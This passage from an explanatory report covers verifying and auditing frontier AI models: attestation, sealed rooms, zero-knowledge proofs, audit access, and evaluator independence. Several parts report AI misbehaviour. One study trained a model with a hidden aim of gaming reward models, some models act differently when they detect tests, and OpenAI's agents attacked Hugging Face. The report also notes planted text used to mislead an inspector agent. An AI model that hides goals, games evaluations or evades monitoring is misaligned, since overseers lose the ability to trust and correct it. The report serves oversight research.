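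Both sides also have to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several vendors' hardware, so that everyone can pick the attestation they trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, since anyone who breaks the security of one vendor's hardware gets the model's weights and the test questions. As with other uses of attestation, the hardware should also be somewhere the company can't tamper with it.

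### AI inspectors

A benchmark works only when a program can score the answers. To check whether a company's software deletes customers' messages after 30 days, for example, somebody has to read the code, and companies rarely want an outsider to do that.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes having an AI agent inside an enclave check the company's confidential files. The company first commits to a hash of every file. The verifier then asks the agent questions, and the agent searches and reads the files before answering true, false, unsure or error. The verifier never sees the files or the agent's reasoning. The agent and the company sign a running record of everything the agent read. If the company changes a file during the audit, the file's hash no longer matches and the audit stops.

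Choosing one of four answers conveys at most 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit secret key. But four sessions of 40 questions could reveal 320 bits, so the limit has to apply to all of a verifier's sessions together. Some secrets, such as whether the company is working on a certain product, fit into a single bit. The company would therefore want to see the questions, or at least agree on their subject, before the agent answers them.

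Rowstron tested the agent on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking among other things whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the agent correctly answered no to both questions for all 21. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were yes, as expected, and the other five appeared to be correct when he checked them. The agent also found that an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described a limit on questions that his code didn't yet have.

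It was less reliable on judgements such as whether the code seemed complete or was of production quality. These answers shouldn't depend on the paper, yet 18 of 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the right paper for a wrong one. He didn't repeat the audits with the same paper, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, a regulator shouldn't fine a company on the basis of one "false" answer from an agent. Rowstron also says he did not check every answer by hand.

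A dishonest company could plant text in its files to mislead the agent. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this, but the signed record would preserve evidence of the attempt, which could help in a later court case. The record is a reasonable deterrent for a company that a court can punish, but it is much less useful against a foreign government.

The test also didn't include the privacy protection. Rowstron simulated the enclave and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet, so Google's service received whatever the agent read. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but he expects it to be worse at the job.

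### A sealed room with two sets of computers

Attested hardware is little help to two states that don't trust each other's chips. They can instead use a secure evaluation environment, an isolated facility where both sides bring their own computers and only the kind of result they agreed on in advance can leave. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose need such a facility to replay sampled requests.

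An inspection might go as follows:

1. Both sides search the room and install their computers, which have no other connection to the outside.
2. The prover sends in the weights and the sampled records over a one-way link.
3. Both computers hash the data and compare the hashes with the prover's earlier commitments.
4. Both computers run the agreed analysis.
5. A simple device compares the two results. It releases the result only if they match and it is on a short list, such as "pass" and "fail".

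A one-way link can be an optical fibre with a light source at the outer end and only a light sensor at the inner end, so the computers in the room can receive data through it but not send any.

The comparison protects both sides. If a hidden program in the verifier's computer encodes part of the weights in its result, that result won't match the correct one from the prover's computer, and the device will release nothing. For the same reason, the prover's computer can't turn a "fail" into a "pass".

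The verifier's computer can still leak a little information by choosing whether to cause a mismatch. Each comparison can reveal one bit, so 300 comparisons could reveal up to 300 bits. The two sides can keep the total lower by stopping after a few mismatches. As with the network taps, they should also release results at fixed times.

Mismatches also give the prover a way to avoid failing. If its computer finds a violation, the prover can report "pass", and the device will record only that the results differed. The two sides therefore need a rule for investigating mismatches, perhaps by repeating the analysis on fresh computers while both watch.

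These checks work only if two untampered computers always get the same result from the same computation, so both sides must be able to replay it exactly. Otherwise, rounding differences could look like sabotage.

Afterwards, the verifier's computer must also stay in the room or be destroyed, because its memory has held the prover's weights.

### What nuclear inspectors tried

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict. Gamma rays from a warhead can help show that it is genuine, but can also reveal details of its design. American laboratories therefore built measuring systems with an "information barrier", which processes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a simple result.

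Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) connected a high-resolution gamma-ray detector to a computer without permanent memory, so switching off the power erased the measurement. Sandia National Laboratories built TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System), which compared an object's gamma rays with a template recorded from a reference warhead. The inspector learned whether the two matched but did not see the measurement.

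These systems are good precedents for limiting what information is disclosed, but weaker precedents for establishing trust, because both sides had to rely on the same equipment. Using two sets of computers is meant to avoid this problem, although both sides still have to trust the device that compares the results.

Identifying the right object is easier for AI models than for warheads. A warhead template is useful only if the reference warhead was genuine, and each measurement varies a little. The hash of an approved model's weights is exact, and both sides can record it when the approving body tests the model. But replaying a large model needs powerful machines that are much harder to inspect than the simple computer used for a radiation measurement, and the sealed room for AI is still mainly a design.

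### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company runs the computation on its own machines, and the verifier doesn't have to trust or visit those machines. The company first commits to the model's weights. For each answer, it then proves a statement such as "the committed model gives this answer to this prompt with these settings". The verifier learns whatever is in the statement, including the prompt, the answer and usually the model's architecture, but nothing else about the weights.

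The proof doesn't show that the committed model is safe, or that the company's chips did nothing else. It also can't hide the regulator's 500 questions from the company, because the company has to run the model on them.

It may seem odd that checking a computation can be easier than doing it. The basic idea is to test the result at a random point. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where

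- *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies *B* by the vector (2, 3), which gives (28, 38). Multiplying *A* by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying *C* by (2, 3) also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the company had changed the 50 in *C* to 51, the last result would have been (104, 239), and the claim would have failed.

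Multiplying two matrices with 4,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes 48 million. A wrong result could pass by luck, but the chance is at most one in two billion if the verifier picks each random number from two billion possibilities.

In this example, the verifier sees the matrices. Real systems use sumcheck, which reduces a claim about the whole computation to a few claims about the committed numbers at random points. The company's answers must then match its commitment. For steps other than multiplication and addition, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

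These proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Different numbers can therefore look the same, as 15 and 3 do on a clock, and a dishonest company might use this to pass off a false calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system released in November 2026, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits every intermediate value so that none can wrap around unnoticed.

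### How much a proof costs

The usual reference point is zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Proving times depend heavily on both software and hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving just 16 tokens on an ordinary processor took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, both tiny models by current standards.

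Newer systems are much faster. The table includes FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The figures for FlashProve and zkLLM are from Solberg's comparison of the two with Sable.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | A pass of 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on an A100 | Yes |
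| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | By default, one token after a 1,024-token window | 223 seconds for 24 proofs on an H100 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A prompt and its whole reply, 4,096 tokens in total | 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 | No |

Per weight and per token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM on this model. Part of the gain comes from a newer GPU, and part from not hiding the weights.

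Sable and FlashProve differ mainly in what they prove. Sable covers every token of the reply, the random choices behind it and the rule for when to stop, so a company can't cut an answer short to save money. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices and would accept a shortened reply as complete. Of the two, though, only FlashProve can currently be used with a secret model.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only short and quick to check. Sable does not claim to be zero-knowledge. Each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. One hundred GPUs could produce that many in under five hours. Sable therefore suits open models. Anyone with enough hardware could also check an open model by replaying the request, but an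 auditor can check a Sable proof in 19 seconds on one processor core, without a GPU or a copy of the weights.

Sable and FlashProve also require a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token only 86.3% of the time. Its test scores fell less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on knowledge and from 88.6% to 88.0% on arithmetic. The company has to serve this version to its customers, because a proof about it doesn't establish exactly what the original computes.

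*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to avoid this by proving answers from the ordinary version of a model, using software that providers already run. That would be a major advance, but the evidence is still limited. The main test took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and the argument that the proof hides the weights is incomplete. The paper's sole author is an independent researcher, and others need to check the results.

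Even with Sable, proving an answer takes 41–50 times as long as computing it. The example site would need roughly 400,000 to 500,000 more chips to prove every answer it served.

### Proving a random sample

The company can instead commit to all its answers and prove only those the verifier draws at random. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs nearly 11,000. If all of a day's proofs pass, the rule of 3/*n* gives 95% confidence that less than about 0.03% of that day's answers are violations. The 100 GPUs would add only 1% to the example site's 10,000 chips.

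At FlashProve's speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 930,000 proofs a day, which would lower the limit to about 0.0003%. But each proof checks only one token, and a cheaper model often picks the same token as the approved one. If it does so 90% of the time, a proof catches only one violation in ten, and the limit rises to about 0.003%. There would also be many false alarms if the company served the ordinary model but proved the whole-number version, because the most likely tokens of FlashProve's two versions differed in 7–9% of positions on standard texts.

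FlashProve's commitment to the weights also works for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, which 100 GPUs would use up in about 18 days. The company would then presumably need to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes, and somehow show that the weights have not changed.

Checking the proofs takes much less computing power than producing them. One hundred GPUs running Sable could produce about 93,000 proofs a day, and 21 processor cores could check them all, though the auditor would receive about 13 terabytes of data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) takes sampling further by checking only parts of each computation. This requires much less computing power than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee.

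### Proofs about training

Proving a training run is much harder, because the proof must cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, uses such proofs to let an auditor check a model and its training data without seeing either. The developer commits to the data and the weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. The auditor can then request a calculation on the data or the model, such as a search for copyrighted images, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. Because the first proof covers all the training data, the auditor can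 also confirm that certain material was not in it, at least if an exact search would find it. The demonstrations used image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than today's language models.

Liang and colleagues check the finished model instead of the training run. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't train the model on those texts after seeing them. An auditor could use this to check a claimed score, or to see whether the model predicts a private document unusually well, which would suggest that it had trained on that document.

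For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to check. At this speed, proving the model's results on 500 questions of that length would take about 18 hours. These are timings of separate operations, so a complete proof could take longer. The result shows only how the finished model performs, not how much computing power the developer used.

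### Which method fits which case

| | Attested hardware | Sealed room | Zero-knowledge proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Whom each side must trust** | The hardware vendor and whoever guards the machine | Its own computers, plus a room, a link and a comparison device that both sides inspect | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| **What can leak** | The result, or everything if someone breaks the hardware | The result, plus up to one bit per comparison | The statement itself, and the company sees the test questions |
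| **Cost** | 2.2 times an unprotected processor in the 2025 prototype, probably much less on GPUs | A guarded facility and two sets of computers | About 40–50 times the cost of the answer with Sable, which doesn't hide the weights |
| **Readiness** | Usable now if nobody tampers with the hardware | A design with nuclear precedents | Working software, but little use in commercial services |

The last row is partly a guess, because researchers rarely test defences under real conditions. In the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed, evaluations on commercial services were less than half as common for defences as for attacks.

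Attested hardware is the best fit for the regulator with 500 secret questions. It's the cheapest option, and the questions stay secret, so the regulator can reuse them on the next model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would see the questions, and the regulator would need new ones each time.

A random sample of zero-knowledge proofs makes more sense for a customer of a closed model, who has no secret questions to protect and can't visit the data centre. Two rival states could also use such proofs, since neither would have to trust the other's chips. But most current systems prove a whole-number version of the model, and a state may refuse to run its most important models that way. The sealed room can replay the ordinary version, if the two states can agree on where to build it and who guards it.

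## Auditing a model and its developer

A sealed room or an attested chip can show that the approved model answered 12 of a regulator's 500 secret questions about weapons, but not that the regulator asked the right questions or that the company handles the model as carefully as it claims. To check those things, auditors have to test the model in several ways, read the company's records and talk to its staff.

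Suppose the company claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to anyone building a biological weapon, and that it followed its own safety policy before the release. An audit of these claims might go like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on criteria, including what would count as "meaningful help".
2. The auditor discloses its ties to the company.
3. The company gives the auditor access to the model, documents and staff.
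4. The auditor tests the model.
5. The auditor reviews the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers.
6. The auditor publishes an opinion, with its evidence and limits.
7. The auditor checks whether the company has fixed any problems, and updates the opinion when the system changes.

### Criteria and independence

A company's own policy is a convenient standard to audit against, but it may be lax. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors also apply regulations and industry best practices.

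An audit's result can depend on the criterion the auditor uses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

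In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter proposing minimum conditions for the independence of evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

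On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, which seems to break the condition about other business. NPR notes that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

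METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### What each kind of access can reveal

An auditor who can use only the public interface tests the model and its filters together. If the auditor asks a dangerous question and gets no answer, they can't tell whether the model was unable to answer or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because somebody could later get around the filter or steal the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends also testing a version without safeguards, to estimate the worst case.

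| Access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious failures of the filters | Abilities that take more skill to bring out, and anything about other models |
| Weights and internal values | What the model can do without safeguards or after further training, and some signs of hidden behaviour | How the company uses the model and who decided to release it |
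| Documents and staff | Gaps between policy and practice, earlier incidents, and unfavourable tests that the company left out | Whatever the records omit and the staff conceal or don't know |

Anthropic compared some of these kinds of access in a 2025 experiment. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim. It tried to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team had only an interface and did not find it.

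Four teams are too few for a reliable comparison. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which helped more. A regulator that can get only one might prefer the data, since people can search text directly, whereas tools for reading a model's internals are still immature.

Automated auditors have done less well on the same problem. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had an AI agent investigate this model. The agent found the aim in about 13% of runs, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. If the runs were independent, ten would have about a 75% chance of finding the aim at least once, but someone would still have to pick the right answer out from the wrong ones. Rowstron's AI inspector was also unreliable on matters of judgement. For now, such tools seem best suited to producing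 leads for a human auditor.

Access to internal documents and staff can also change an auditor's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes what METR received for its reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Later in the year, METR received about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public August report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up, which a reader of that report alone could hardly have established.

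Access is of little use if evaluators don't have enough time to run their tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. It received four and reduced the scope of its tests. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice, according to NPR.

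### What a clean test result supports

Suppose the auditor sends the model 500 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If these were a random sample of the dangerous requests the model will face, the auditor could be 95% confident that it will answer fewer than 0.6% of them (3/*n*, where *n* is the number of requests tested).

For some risks, 0.6% is still too high, because a person who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and auditors can't randomly sample tricks that nobody has invented yet.

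A failed safety test is usually more conclusive than a passed one. One correct and dangerous answer shows that the model can produce it, while 500 refusals may only mean that the auditor's prompts were poor. Testers have to work hard to bring out everything a model can do, which is one reason four days is so little time.

Clean results are even weaker evidence if the model can detect tests. Suppose it detects that 90% of the 500 requests are tests and always refuses those. Only the other 50 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the 95% limit rises from 0.6% to 6%. If it detects every test, the 500 refusals provide no evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test.

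Researchers disagree about how far this has gone. NPR quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that test results reveal much about how models behave outside the test settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal.

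Auditors can reduce the problem by examining records of real use, since this doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real work. If a model has spent three months writing code for a company's engineers, the auditor can search the records for attempts to deceive the engineers. The search can still miss behaviour that the company didn't record or that the model hasn't yet had occasion to show.

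### Reviewing the safeguards and the company

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen:

- **The auditor examines the wrong system.** The public chatbot may be safe while an internal version has fewer restrictions and access to more tools.
- **The system changes.** The company might loosen a filter or let the model search the web a week after the audit.
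- **Safe parts combine badly.** A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but carry it out as part of an agent that splits the job into innocent-looking steps.
- **The protection is in the wrong place.** The company may guard its public service well and its stored weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

A review of safeguards has to cover more than the filters. The auditor can switch off each safeguard in turn to see how much the others depend on it, and compare the version of the system it tested with the one customers use. It can also ask who may overrule a failed safety test and look for cases where someone did.

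Suppose the company that made the biological weapons claim has a policy requiring a second team to approve every release. The signed approval shows that the team agreed, but meeting notes and separate interviews might reveal that its members had only an afternoon to read 200 pages.

### The opinion and the follow-up

Auditors should state in their opinion what they examined, how confident they are and what they couldn't check. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let the company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. If the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against the company.

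An auditor's opinion is hard for others to check when it rests on confidential evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

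METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it thanks to help from AI. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too.

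That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but outsiders then have to rely on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another auditor with the same access might reach a different estimate. A company could reduce this reliance by showing the full evidence to a second auditor.

An opinion also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, in depth once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident should trigger an extra review, and software should monitor the settings that may change daily. If one of these changes undermines the opinion, the opinion should lapse automatically.

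### Moving up the four assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and co-authors at many other organisations proposed the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to promote outside audits. Some co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

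The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Change | What the auditor needs in addition | What could still escape notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 to 2 | Months instead of weeks, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its chips, and interviews across several teams | Long-running concealment, and problems outside the sample |
| Level 2 to 3 | Several years of continuous access, full access to every model, authority to examine anything, and payment from someone other than the company | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or the chips |
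| Level 3 to 4 | Several teams that share no dependencies, attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in the cryptography |

An auditor mainly needs more time and cooperation to get from level 1 to level 2. At level 2, it would, for example, repeat some of the company's safety tests to see whether it gets the same results. It would also confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use, perhaps with the statistical tests that identify a model from its answers.

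Level 3 requires a complete account of the company's computing, so that a large secret training run would show up. No one yet knows how accurate such accounting would be. Level 4 depends on hardware that can withstand tampering by its owner, which doesn't exist yet. In the paper, this level is meant for the highest stakes, such as an agreement between the US and China.

In January 2026, the paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It forecast that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026. It said level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

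### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testing before a release is fairly well established. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's practice to GPT-4. Embedded evaluation is newer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, which lets them follow a model through training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

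Anthropic has since set up three tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, and six of its staff have desks, company laptops and access to internal tools. This arrangement is separate from the assessment that METR published in November.

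On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's work is less like an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

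Apollo has published detailed terms, which allow a comparison with METR's position at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Systems** | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees who are not pre-approved |
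| **Publication** | No prior approval | Two reports, but no information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

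The rule about employee discussions could keep important information out of Apollo's published findings. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and no record of it exists, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

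Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Judging by the published terms, he seems to be right. METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer to that level, though it isn't complete. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic generally withholds details of model design because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR's team must not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

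Neither arrangement reaches level 3. METR's six researchers may have more than level 2 requires in some respects, but they can't examine everything, and no second team checks their work.

### Which commitments are binding

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees both sets of reports. According to National Law Review, the accord has no penalties and assigns no government agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor for a week, publish nothing and still claim to have complied.

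California has gone further by passing laws about the people who do the audits. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations (SB 813) and another that creates a registry of evaluators (AB 1405). A group of experts was due to report in November on whether developers must accept embedded evaluators and what counts as an adequate audit.

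Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would be a stronger duty. But NPR reported just after the accord that no law yet required outside evaluations, so the Illinois duty may not be in force yet.

| Arrangement | Binding on AI developers? |
| --- | --- |
| White House accord | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No law requires them, though the agreements set terms for those taking part |
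| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding law, but for setting standards and registering evaluators rather than making every developer undergo an audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits would be binding once the duty takes effect |
| EU AI Act | It recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them |

A legal duty would give auditors more bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can currently almost dictate terms to evaluators. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor bills, thinks strong requirements can prevent audits done just for show. Much would depend on details such as a minimum testing period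 and a right to interview staff.

Customers and insurers could also demand audits without waiting for a law. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage suggests that insurers might refuse to cover businesses that rely heavily on AI unless an independent party has evaluated the models.

### Who should pay the auditor

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to set safety standards and license private organisations to check them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023. Scholl summarises the case for it, while arguing against it, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Developers would join voluntarily in return for some protection from lawsuits. The government would decide what outcome it wants, and the licensed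 organisations would compete to find better ways of measuring it. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Freedman hopes the system would also keep technical facts separate from political decisions.

Scholl objects that developers would choose the most lenient auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency was reluctant to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately.

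A company can raise its chance of a clean report by shopping around for auditors. Suppose each of three auditors would wrongly clear a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the company can ask all three and publish only the best result, its chance of a clean report rises from 30% to 66%.

Scholl considers assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from shopping for a lax one. But he argues it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. He adds that some customers might even prefer a lax auditor, because they wouldn't bear all the harm if a model caused a disaster.

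The comparison with credit ratings is persuasive about incentives, but it doesn't rule out every kind of private auditor. Hadfield and Clark's version, unlike Fathom's, would let the private regulator impose penalties. Regulators could also require companies to disclose every audit they commission, so they can't hide the unfavourable ones.

Another partial remedy would be to give auditors models with planted faults, as Anthropic did with its four teams, and publish how many faults each auditor finds. A poor auditor could then lose its reputation within months, before its mistakes cause any harm. The auditors shouldn't know which models contain planted faults, since people also try harder when they recognise a test.

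Evaluators face pressure over access as well as payment. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they have to watch what they say, or companies may not give them access again. METR takes no fees but faces the same problem. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund. Anthropic also supports pooled or government funding in the long run. With a shared fund, companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly, but evaluators would still need a company's permission for access unless a law gave them a right to it.

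### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An auditor also relies on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, and METR had examined internal records of the same incident.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers on their dismissals. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In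 KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter mentioned, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private.

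Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but six weeks later OpenAI announced two further assessments with METR. The announcement is evidence against a complete break with outside evaluators, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the three.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because they can't tell which rule their colleagues broke. Before interviewing OpenAI's staff, an auditor could ask the company to state in writing what employees may share and to promise not to dismiss anyone for staying within those limits.

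## Monitoring and verifying autonomous agents

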